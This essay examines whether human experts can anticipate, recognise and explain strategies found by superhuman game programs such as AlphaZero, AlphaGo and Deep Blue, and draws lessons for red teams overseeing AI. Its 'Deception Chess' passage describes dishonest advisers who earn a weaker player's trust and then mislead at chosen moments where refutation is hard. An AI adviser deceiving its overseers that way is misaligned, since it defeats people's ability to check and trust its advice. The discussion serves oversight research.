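Sadler compared reading AlphaZero's games to finding the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine, world champion for most of the period from 1927 to 1946. Keene (2019), reviewing the book in *Game changer*, says that it likens AlphaZero's style to Garry Kasparov's, because AlphaZero attacks, sacrifices and seeks the initiative while keeping its own king safe. AlphaZero's rook's pawn advances also had a precedent, since the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was fond of them decades earlier. But similarities of style are weak evidence that experts foresaw AlphaZero's strategies, because plenty of players admired Alekhine's sacrifices without expecting a program to make similar ones in quiet positions.

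The Berlin defence is a more exact case. It is a reply to the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, in which Black brings out a second knight on the third move. Experts long considered it slightly worse for Black than the usual pawn move. Vladimir Kramnik championed it and relied on it when he won the world title from Kasparov in 2000, seventeen years before AlphaZero.

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch four times. In two runs, the final network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 percent. In the other two, it gave the older pawn move between 85 and 90 percent. Kramnik, a co-author, was therefore right that the Berlin is a sound defence, but the experiment doesn't show that it is better than the alternative. It also shows that luck in training can decide which of two good moves the network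 prefers, so an expert who understood the opening perfectly could still have predicted the wrong one.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether the network had learned the concepts that human players use. They defined each concept as a calculation that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while a more complicated one measures how safe the king is. Many came from the handwritten evaluation of an old version of Stockfish, and the team wrote another 116.

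The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. For each concept and layer, the team trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to work out the concept's value from a weighted sum of those numbers. They trained it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. For concepts on a continuous scale, they scored it by

r² = 1 - (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the mean)

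A probe that is always right scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers repeated the process at many stages of training. They also trained probes on the raw board to check whether the network had made the information easier to extract.

Probes found many chess concepts in AlphaZero's trained network. They could recover Stockfish's overall score from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75, and could tell with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate or could capture a queen. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's assessment of a position, and the values settled close to the ones beginners learn.

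Other concepts were hard or impossible to find. The probes did badly on several pawn concepts, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be at fault, because it forced each probe to rely on few of the network's activations, while information about pawns may be spread over many. Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to recover from the later layers as training went on, which fits the impression that AlphaZero treats material differently.

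Probes can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. They can also find only the concepts that researchers thought to define, so they would miss a strategic idea without a human name, however important it was to AlphaZero's play. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero rediscovered much of human chess, but it does not measure how much else the program discovered.

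Before seeing the study's probe results, Kramnik looked at samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero from early in training. He concluded that the network first learned the value of material, then improved at king safety, and later learned to judge which attacks would work. The measurements showed a similar order, with material first and king safety later. This gives some idea of how well human concepts can describe an engine's play, but these versions were still learning the basics, so the test was easier than describing what the finished program does better than Kramnik.

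### Two histories of the first move

AlphaZero and human players reached similar openings from opposite directions. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, H = -Σ p log₂ p, where p is each move's share. An entropy of H bits means as much variety as 2^H equally popular moves.

In 135 recorded games from before 1800, the entropy of White's first move was only 0.33 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves, as they explored other openings. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves equally likely, at 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, its networks were down to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or about seven to eight moves. Some of this variety comes from randomness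 that the developers added to keep the training games varied.

Most of the narrowing happened in a short period early in training, when the combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies to the king's pawn advance rose from 20 percent to about 80 percent. Matthew Lai of DeepMind told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero rediscovered many opening sequences that people often play. As training continued, it often dropped them because it found ways to refute them.

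In an older study, *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, Levene and Bar-Ilan found a strong association between human and engine choices in 26 opening positions. Unlike AlphaZero, those engines played their openings from prepared books, which programmers could compile from human games, so the similarity may partly reflect copying.

### How often people choose the engine's move

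Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, measures how often players' moves agree with an engine's across whole games. His University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Week 3*, define the simplest measure as the percentage of moves on which a player chose the engine's first-listed move. Other measures also count a move of equal value, or any of the engine's first three choices. For the world's best players, the first-move share is usually between 50 and 60 percent, excluding memorised openings. The share varies with the engine, its search time and the positions included.

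The share of moves on which a player matches an engine is a poor measure of how much the player understands, because obvious replies raise it and choosing an equally good alternative lowers it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared versions of Leela with amateurs on Lichess. One strong version chose the same move as the human 40 percent of the time, whether the human was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, even though the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1900 would score about 99 points out of 100 against one rated 1100.

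What matters more is how much the other moves cost. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, rate players by the quality of their moves, as judged by an engine that is ideally much stronger than any human. In tournament games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 gave away an estimated 0.057 pawns per move, and players rated 2200 about 0.088. The first figure sounds tiny, but over 40 moves it adds up to

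40 × 0.057 ≈ 2.3 pawns

Against another human of the same strength, the two players' errors roughly cancel out. An engine loses very little through its own errors, and a deficit of more than two pawns usually loses the game. This calculation is rough because real losses tend to come from a few larger mistakes, and an engine may set harder problems than a human opponent. But it shows how a player can lose every game to an engine despite choosing the engine's move more than half the time and losing almost nothing on most other moves.

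According to slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, when the engine Rybka rated exactly two moves as equal best, human players chose the first one listed almost 60 percent of the time. The suspected cause is that the first move had scored higher in a shallow search, and the second caught up only when the engine searched deeper. If so, people are drawn to moves whose merits appear early and may miss those whose merits appear later.

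A person and an engine may choose the same move for different reasons. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, quotes the builders of an early chess machine, who wrote in 1990 that it "reaches the same ends by different means." A person may play the engine's move as part of a plan that the engine would never follow, and their choices will then differ a few moves later.

### What kinds of strategy did experts miss?

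Most of the famous surprises broke a teaching rule, including the early 3-3 invasion and second-line stones in Go, the donk bet in poker, and the early advance of the rook's pawn in chess. TD-Gammon's answer to Sylvester's 4-4 contradicted the accepted ranking of points. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, the most famous surprise of all, also went against convention. One writer published by the American Go Association remarked that a year earlier, any strong player would have laughed at a weak player who invaded at 3-3 so soon. Such ridicule discourages people from testing a move, so the rule can survive untested for decades.

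But these examples come from writers who were looking for surprises, and a surprising move is easier to describe when it breaks a rule. A small improvement that breaks no rule would be less likely to appear in a book or magazine. Nobody has taken a random sample of the engines' best moves and counted how many broke a rule.

Delayed benefits explain well why experts failed to foresee the chess sacrifices, which may take 25 moves to bring an advantage, further than anyone can calculate in a complicated position. This explanation also fits the Go examples, where the value of a wall depends on fights that have not begun. It fits poker less well, because a donk bet can pay off at once. In backgammon the obstacle was luck, because a play that gains a tenth of a point per game is very hard to notice among the swings of the dice. Experts had no reliable way to measure such a small gain until programs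 could play out thousands of games.

The rules were also right much of the time. Pluribus learned not to limp, and AlphaZero's piece values came out close to the textbook ones. A red team that had listed everything teachers warned against would have named the split, the early invasion and the donk bet before any engine played them. But the list would also have included limping and many other bad moves, and the team could not have told from it which warnings were wrong. It would also have left out the plan that surprised Sadler, which depended on the position in that game.

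## Can experts recognise a strong move they would not have played?

Experts erred in opposite ways in the two best-known cases. In 2016, professional Go players thought a good move by AlphaGo was a mistake. In 1997, Garry Kasparov recognised that Deep Blue had played an excellent move but suspected that a person had chosen it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol in Seoul on March 10, 2016. On move 37 it made a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side facing the centre. Players often do this to a stone on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, where he could answer by pushing along underneath and taking more territory with each move. Most players thought this gave away too much territory.

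Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's developers had trained one of its networks to predict human moves, using about 30 million moves by strong amateurs on a Go server. The estimate probably came from that network, in which case it describes those amateurs better than professionals in a title match. Google gave the same figure for the move that won Lee the fourth game, so a human can find a move rated this unlikely.

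On the English-language broadcast, one commentator called move 37 very surprising and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. A viewer in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that Michael Redmond, who holds the highest professional rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, as if someone had entered the move wrongly. The viewer remembers commentators first suspecting a "misclick", then not understanding the move, then calling it bad, and finally accepting it. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by emeraldemon, one player had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move in this game, and guessed that it was the shoulder hit.

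Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then helped DeepMind test it, told a reporter that the move seemed odd to him for about ten seconds. Then he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) connects the move to an early threat that AlphaGo had made near the bottom of the board. Players normally save such a threat for later, but the shoulder hit helped to justify it, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

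Most experts needed much longer than Fan. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) describes an even game in which the commentators were unsure who was winning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the commentators kept changing their minds while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose through the second half. The American Go E-Journal reported him as saying that the program was confident from the midway point. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind.

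Analysis by later programs gives move 37 a smaller role in AlphaGo's win than the British Go Association's report, which names it as the apparent turning point. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, published in 2019, presents an analysis by KataGo, a free Go program that would have exchanged one other pair of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer writes in the LessWrong discussion that a recent version of the network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. But the evaluation hardly changes around move 37, other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. The commentators who thought the move was a mistake were therefore wrong, and those who later credited it with the win probably were too.

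The developer adds that move 37 involves no critical tactics and that its likely continuations are easy to see. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals at the time could therefore see the likely continuations and still misjudge the move.

### A bishop move that looked human

Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue. In the second, on May 4, he aimed for a position in which the pawns blocked one another, because programs of the time usually played such positions badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him.

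At move 36, grandmasters in the audience expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6 and win two pawns, according to The Independent's *Chess* column. Kasparov could then have advanced his e-pawn, freeing his queen and bishop for a counterattack. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, directly in front of the e-pawn. This won nothing at once, but it left Kasparov with no active plan, and he resigned eight moves later.

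Experts readily recognised this as strong play. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes by grandmaster John Nunn, who called the bishop move "cruel". Nunn noted that most programs, including two leading commercial ones, immediately went for the pawns. He wondered whether Deep Blue had searched very deeply or had some subtle programming.

Kasparov's team was more suspicious. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall in *A new era* that Deep Blue had been taking three or four minutes per move and then took fifteen. It had also gone from playing for material in the first game to ignoring it in the second. They considered an innocent explanation, that IBM's team had held back the program's new abilities in the first game.

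The next day, Kasparov learned that he had resigned a position he could apparently have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king forever. After the third game, he suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he believed only the world's top players could find the bishop move, and that he could not see how a machine that found it would miss an "easy" draw.

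Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, thought the explanation was obvious. Deep Blue had been planning the queen move, but its score fell as the program searched further, so it took extra time and found something better. Everything it needed to see was within its search depth, while the draw was a few moves too deep. Kasparov was ranking the two discoveries by how hard they would be for a person. (The accounts disagree about the long think: Schaeffer and Plaat attach it to the bishop move, and Kasparov's team to a capture two moves earlier.)

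IBM denied that anyone had helped the machine, and later released its logs. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, wrote in a comment on Silver's article that IBM gave him copies in 1997. Another commenter objected that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them. Better evidence came from engines unconnected to IBM. Three leading engines of 2015 chose the same pawn exchange as Deep Blue. Kasparov writes in his memoir *Deep Thinking*, in a passage quoted by the forum user dkl in *Deep Blue* (2021), that he was wrong and owes the team an apology. The engine on his laptop slightly preferred the bishop move in less than ten seconds. This removes his main reason for suspicion, though it doesn't prove what happened in 1997.

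The grandmasters' queen move was also good. If White follows it with the same bishop move, the engine Komodo gives White an advantage of 0.97 pawns, compared with 0.84 for the line Deep Blue chose. Taking the pawns next would have been a mistake, and the grandmasters overlooked the bishop move that made their queen move work.

Kasparov underestimated what machines could do. A security team could make the same error by blaming a human intruder for something an AI agent did, because the team assumed the agent was incapable of it.

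### What people said before they knew the result

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those he had told the outcome rated it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Similarly, a commentator who knows that AlphaGo won may see merits in move 37 that they would have missed if AlphaGo had lost.

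The strongest evidence about recognition was therefore produced during the games. The broadcast recorded the commentators' confusion about move 37, and the clock recorded how long Lee took to reply. The grandmasters predicted the queen move before Deep Blue played something else, although the newspaper column reporting their prediction appeared afterwards. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances also rose during play, but the public learned this from Hassabis after the win.

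Almost all the praise came after the games had ended. Redmond said after the game that AlphaGo had made "innovative and dangerous looking moves" work. Kierulf wrote his post the same day, knowing the result. Fan's account of his ten seconds may be accurate, but he gave it after AlphaGo had won. In September 2016, the American Go E-Journal (2016) announced detailed commentaries that Fan had written with Gu Li and another top professional. The three had had six months to think and could consult AlphaGo's own assessments. Nunn was also annotating a game he knew White had won.

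AlphaGo also played odd moves that really were bad. In the fourth game, it fell behind, made several strange moves that lost points, and was defeated. In the second game, commentators thought its move 167 was an obvious mistake, but there may have been a good reason for it. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. A leader who gives up points for safety and a losing player with few good options can both make moves that look careless. An observer has to know who is ahead to tell them apart, and the commentators on the second game did not know.

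A fair test would mix strong but strange engine moves with equally strange bad ones. Experts would rate each move without knowing who played it or who won, and researchers could then count how many good moves they rejected and how many bad ones they accepted. Studying famous games would mostly reveal only good moves that experts rejected, because people rarely write about a strange move that simply lost.

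### Checking a move and finding one

People often claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, a red team could evaluate plans it could never have invented. The claim is clearly true of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Computer scientists call the filled-in grid a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone verify an answer, and in this case the evidence is short and conclusive.

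A chess move is harder to check because the opponent gets to reply. Suppose a friend says that White can force checkmate in three moves, and that each side always has thirty legal moves. Finding the solution by trying everything means looking at

30^5 = 24,300,000

sequences of three White moves and two Black replies. If the friend writes down White's best answer to everything Black might do, you only need to check Black's choices, which gives

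30^2 = 900

sequences. In a real puzzle most of Black's replies lose at once, so a person can manage it. Saavedra's ending is easy to check for the same reason: Black has very few replies worth considering.

Now suppose the plan takes 25 White moves to succeed. Black replies 24 times, so a complete solution has to cover 30^24 sequences, or about 3 × 10^35. Checking them all is far easier than searching all 30^49 possibilities, but nobody can do either. Engines reduce the work by skipping replies that cannot matter, but they still have to stop before the end and estimate the outcome.

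A person can follow every move in the single line of play that an engine displays and still not know whether the plan works, because the line leaves out nearly all of the opponent's other replies. Computed endgame tablebases can settle whether a plan works when only a few pieces are left, but the positions in these two games had far too many pieces.

Complexity theory makes this difficulty more formal. It studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results apply to versions of chess and Go played on boards of any size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese ko rules, which forbid a player to recapture a stone immediately if that would repeat the previous position. EXPTIME-complete problems are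 the hardest of those that a computer can solve within time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. No method can solve every case of them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size.

These theorems are about how hard it is to find the answer. If every winning position also had a short certificate that was quick to check, then every problem in EXPTIME would have one, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The results also depend on the rules. The chess proof leaves out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Robson's proof doesn't automatically extend to Go rules that ban every repeated position. The theorems also don't show how hard a particular position on an ordinary board is, and it may be trivial.

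Showing that a move is bad is often easier than showing that it is good, because one strong reply can be enough. If a chess move loses the queen in two moves, a beginner can follow the demonstration. To show that move 37 was a mistake, a critic needed a reply that punished it, and KataGo's evaluation suggests that there wasn't one.

The same difference matters when people review an AI agent's work. If someone claims that a change to a program lets outsiders read passwords, a reviewer can confirm it by running the attack. No single demonstration can establish that the change is harmless, because that claim covers every later situation in which the program might run.

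### Telling engine moves from human ones

Chess officials now worry that human players are secretly using computers, the reverse of Kasparov's suspicion that a human was behind a machine's moves. Regan dates his research to the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of getting help from a computer. The manager published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched an engine's. Such figures mean little unless one knows how often an honest player of the same strength would match the engine in the same positions.

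Statistical detection tries to supply that comparison. Suppose a model predicts that an honest player with a certain rating will choose the engine's first move in 55 percent of 200 positions, or 110 times. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 7.0

A player who matches the engine 140 times is about 4.3 standard deviations above the expected number. Roughly one honest player in 100,000 would match it that often by chance.

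The same calculation shows that the method can reveal little about a single move, even though one good hint at the critical moment may decide a game. Suppose the 200 positions come from five games, and the player consults an engine once in each. Those five moves will all match the engine's choice, but about 2.75 of them would have matched anyway. The expected total rises by only 2.25, or a third of a standard deviation, which is far too little to notice.

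Strong players believe they can sometimes sense cheating that statistical analysis does not detect. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen left a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann. Carlsen later wrote that Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused in critical positions while outplaying him. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Regan analysed Niemann's recent in-person games and found no evidence of cheating. Carlsen's impression rested partly on Niemann's manner, so even if it had been right, it would not show that experts can identify an engine's move from the board alone.

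Yke Bauke Eisma and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Turing tests in chess* (2024). They had 24 chess players each play eight fast games against hidden opponents: a human, full-strength Stockfish, a weakened Stockfish and Maia, a network trained to imitate human play. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use thinking time to tell them apart. The players usually identified full-strength Stockfish as an engine but often took Maia for a human. They often described the weakened Stockfish's moves as strange.

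The players could often tell when they were facing a superhuman engine. But they judged after each game, and a crushing loss is a strong clue. A person can notice that an opponent is far too strong without recognising which of its moves decided the game. An engine that imitates human habits, as Maia did, removes even that clue.

### Choosing between advisers

A weaker player who cannot judge a move alone might still learn from stronger players who argue about it. In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane began organising games of "Deception Chess" to test this, following a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, and receives advice from three experts who are stronger than both. One expert tries to help, and the other two try to make the player lose. The player knows this but not which expert is honest.

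This setup resembles one in which a person asks AI systems for help judging a plan but cannot tell which of them to trust. Zane has published too few games to show how often the weaker player succeeds, and the results would also depend on how far apart the players are in skill and how long they have to talk.

The expert advisers can challenge one another, which makes their advice easier to check. If a dishonest adviser recommends a move that loses a rook, an honest one can point to the reply that captures the rook, and the player can verify this on the board. The player then needs to check only the disputed line, not every possible game. These challenges stop helping when the line ends in a position that the player cannot evaluate. For example, if one adviser says that White's bishop will dominate the game and another says that it will be useless, neither can prove it in a few moves.

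The dishonest experts can also give good advice for most of the game to win the player's trust. Suppose they try to mislead the player at ten critical moments, and the player has a 90 percent chance of seeing through each attempt. The chance of seeing through all ten is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

and a single success may be enough to lose the game. They can also choose when to lie, and would do best to wait for a quiet position in which the honest adviser has no short refutation to offer.

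## Can experts explain a strategy that is known to be correct?

Experts struggled to explain move 37 partly because nobody knew for certain whether it was the best move. Some chess endings don't have this problem, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position. Players have had such answers since the 1970s and have turned some into advice a person can follow, but others are still only lists of moves.

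### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase is a computed table giving the correct result and best moves for every position with a few pieces left. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game. Take king and queen against king and rook. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares, with either side to move, in

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 2 = 30,498,048

ways. Many of these are illegal or are mirror images of one another, which leaves about 3.5 million to store. The program then works as follows:

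1. It marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. All remaining positions are draws.

If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table that it built earlier. It also records how long each win takes. The winner wants the shortest route and the loser the longest, so if D counts single moves by either side,

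D(won position) = 1 + the smallest D among the lost positions it can reach

D(lost position) = 1 + the largest D among the positions it can reach

For example, if White has a king on b3 and a rook on h1, and Black's king is on b1, Black is checkmated, so D = 0. If the rook is on h2 instead and it is White's move, D = 1, because the rook can give checkmate on h1. If the rook is still on h2 but Black's king is on a1 and it is Black's move, the king's only legal move is to b1, which gives the previous position, so D = 2. A chess teacher would say that White's king guards the squares Black's king needs to leave the edge, but the table contains only the number 2.

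### Queen against rook

Chess books had long taught that the queen beats the rook, and strong players assumed they could win this ending. The computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the table for it and gave it to his chess machine Belle. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls that he challenged top players at a tournament in New Jersey to win with the queen. They said it was quite easy, then failed again and again.

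The best-recorded attempts are by the American grandmaster Walter Browne, in 1978. Under the fifty-move rule, he had fifty moves to take the rook or give checkmate before the game became a draw. Perfect play needs at most 31 from any winning position. DavidMMIX reports in *Browne v Belle* that Browne stopped the first game after 45 moves and conceded a draw. He then studied the ending for a few weeks and tried again. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* reports that he won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed.

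Browne therefore took at least 19 more moves than he needed. He had learned a method that was good enough, but not how to match the table's moves. He had no moves to spare, though, and one success doesn't show how often he could have repeated it.

The usual lesson on this ending dates from the eighteenth century, when François-André Philidor analysed a position in which the rook stays close to its king. White wastes a move with the queen so that Black has to play. Black is then in zugzwang, meaning that every available move makes the position worse. The rook has to leave its king, and the queen soon attacks both at once and wins the rook. Belle made this harder by moving the rook away early, to squares where the queen had no such double attack. That looks reckless to a human player, and the books had little advice on how to beat it. DavidMMIX names a series of zugzwangs in the last 16 moves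 of Browne's win as the technique to remember.

The queen-against-rook ending stayed hard for the next generation even after the answers were published. ChessBase describes a later game in which Peter Svidler had the queen and Boris Gelfand defended with the rook almost flawlessly. On move 85 Gelfand allowed a double attack that would have won, but Svidler missed it. Svidler was a leading grandmaster who knew the endgame tables well and could have looked up the move in seconds at home.

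### From a table to advice

John Nunn, the grandmaster who annotated Deep Blue's bishop move, has probably done more than anyone to turn endgame tables into advice. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he worked through more than twenty combinations of pieces for which Thompson had computed tables.

Much of the work was deciding which moves needed a reason. In a won position there may be six winning moves, one of which wins fastest. ChessBase's notes to the Svidler game give a move an exclamation mark if it is the only one that brings mate closer, whereas Nunn gave one if it was the only move that kept the win. Nunn's convention is more useful to a player, who can win with any of the six moves but has to find the right one when only one wins.

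Nunn also looked for positions of mutual zugzwang, in which whoever has to move does worse than if it were the other side's turn. A table can list all of them for an ending. The attacker can aim to reach one with the opponent to move, and many puzzling waiting moves make sense once a player knows which of these positions they lead to.

Nunn identified a defence against the queen that he called the third-rank defence. The rook guards the third row from the edge and keeps White's king at a distance. Rubery gives an example in which perfect play leads to mate in 19 moves and wonders how many players in his country could win it. Knowing the name is not enough to win, but a player who has studied the defence can recognise it with the pieces on different squares and will know to break the rook's control of that row. Nunn's description therefore meets the standard for explaining a strategy, because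 it helps in positions that the player has never memorised.

When Nunn thought he had found a rule, he could check it against the table, and a single wrong result would show him an exception. People who study an AI system's plans usually can't do this. Go professionals who explained AlphaGo's moves had no such check, so a plausible but false explanation could go uncorrected for years.

### Two bishops against a knight

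Experts had been wrong about the result of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position with the knight diagonally next to a corner and its king close by. For more than a century, players believed that a defender who reached it would draw. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops win from almost every position, including this one, although it can take 66 moves. The defender can still draw under the fifty-move rule. The international chess federation raised the limit to 75 moves for this and several other endings around 1990, and went back to fifty a few years later.

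The British endgame specialist John Roycroft tried to master the ending and described the attempt in a 1988 paper, *Expert Against the Oracle*. Few people were better qualified than Roycroft, who had founded *EG*, a magazine devoted to endgame studies, and written a well-regarded book about them. He could look up any position in the table, and he had far more time than a player has during a game.

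Roycroft could describe the general course of the win. White drives the defender into Kling and Horwitz's position, forces the knight out, and then has to stop it from settling in another corner. But he did not learn to win reliably against the table's defence. The hardest part came after the knight had left that position, when for long stretches he could not explain the purpose of the best moves.

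This partial understanding is enough for some uses. A player deciding whether to enter the ending with the knight needs only to know that the old defence fails and roughly how White breaks it. A red team can likewise warn engineers that a safeguard can fail, and in what order the steps occur, without being able to carry out the attack. Roycroft's difficulty matters more to someone who has to respond move by move.

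### Wins that nobody can follow

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Lewis Stiller used a supercomputer to solve chess endings with six pieces. With a rook and a bishop against two knights, he found a position in which White wins but needs 223 moves to make the first decisive capture. With a rook and a knight against two knights, he found one that needs 243. Later tables for seven pieces contain a win that takes 517 moves to reach a simpler ending and another that takes 549 moves to reach checkmate.

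Players who went through these wins found no rationale for most of the moves. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would be no better at such an ending than someone who had learned chess the day before. Over 200 moves, no feature a player would normally look at, such as king safety or knight activity, improves steadily. The only visible sign of progress is the table's count, which falls by one with each move.

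The length of these wins can't be the only problem. Checkmate with a bishop and a knight against a bare king takes up to 33 moves, about as long as winning with queen against rook, and many club players learn it in a few hours. White drives the king to the edge, then along it to a corner of the bishop's colour, and mates there. A player who knows these aims can work out most of the moves. Nobody has found similar aims for the 243-move win.

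These wins may still have an explanation. The table always gives the fastest win, and a slower one might pass through stages that a person could describe, as Browne's did. Hardly anyone has looked for an explanation. Rook and knight against two knights almost never occurs in a real game, and no specialist has studied it the way Roycroft studied the two bishops. The failure to explain these wins is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly reflects how little anyone would gain from an explanation.

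### Michie's demand

Roycroft's study belonged to a research programme led by Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research. Michie argued that machines should have to express their knowledge in a form that people can use. He worried that operators of power stations and military warning systems would have to act on a computer's advice in an emergency without being able to understand it.

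Michie said that usable knowledge has to fit through a "human window". Nobody can memorise the 3.5 million entries in a table for queen against rook, even though using the table takes almost no calculation. A program that searches ahead needs little memory, but it examines millions of positions for each move, which no person can do. A person needs something in between, with few enough rules to remember and little enough work in applying each one.

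In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. The weak standard requires only that a system perform better as it sees more data. The strong standard also requires it to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong standard requires it to teach a person well enough that they perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

By itself, an engine like Leela meets only the weak standard, because its knowledge is in the adjustable values of a network. Researchers have since extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The ultra-strong standard is useful because it doesn't depend on whether people feel they have understood. A commentator may find an explanation of move 37 satisfying and still not choose better moves in the next game.

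### When a correct explanation makes people worse

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong standard. A system learned a rule about relations between things from examples and wrote it as a short logic program. Participants could not work out the rule from the examples, but they applied it correctly after seeing the logic program. People can therefore easily use some ideas that they struggle to find themselves, which is encouraging for red teams that hope to learn from a stronger system.

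A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues disguised tic-tac-toe so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They showed some participants the rules of a winning strategy that a program had learned, and left others to learn by themselves. Some explanations significantly improved people's play compared with learning alone, and others made it significantly worse.

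The researchers explain the difference with two limits, which they call a cognitive window. The rule must be simple enough for a person to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

Players are often advised to make two threats at once, because the opponent can block only one. This advice is short and saves the player from examining every reply. A full rule for an earlier move might have to specify which threat to make, where the opponent must block, whether that block creates a threat of its own, and how to make the double threat afterwards. A player who tries to keep all of this in mind may do worse than one who simply looks at the board. In this experiment, the program had learned a correct strategy, but people did worse with some of its rules because the rules were too demanding to follow.

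In a later study, Ai and colleagues taught people machine-learned ideas about sorting. They found that participants understood more when they learned simpler ideas before the complicated ones that build on them. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a list into parts, sorting each part and merging the results.

These were small tasks that participants could finish in one sitting. Nobody has run the equivalent trial on two bishops against a knight, although the materials exist. Researchers could give two groups of strong players the table, give one group a machine-written explanation as well, and test both groups on new positions.

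### 722 manuscripts

The same difficulty now arises in mathematics on a much larger scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9 percent of the total.

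OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

A proof checker can catch such errors. Lean, the best-known one, tests whether each step of a proof written in its formal language follows from the earlier ones. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, around 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three withdrawn papers did not come with any.

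People still have to check which statement the code proves. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main result.

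With Lean, people only have to understand the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, which may fill a page, while the program checks a proof that may fill hundreds. But they can understand the statement and definitions without learning anything about why the theorem is true.

### Two proofs, two kinds of understanding

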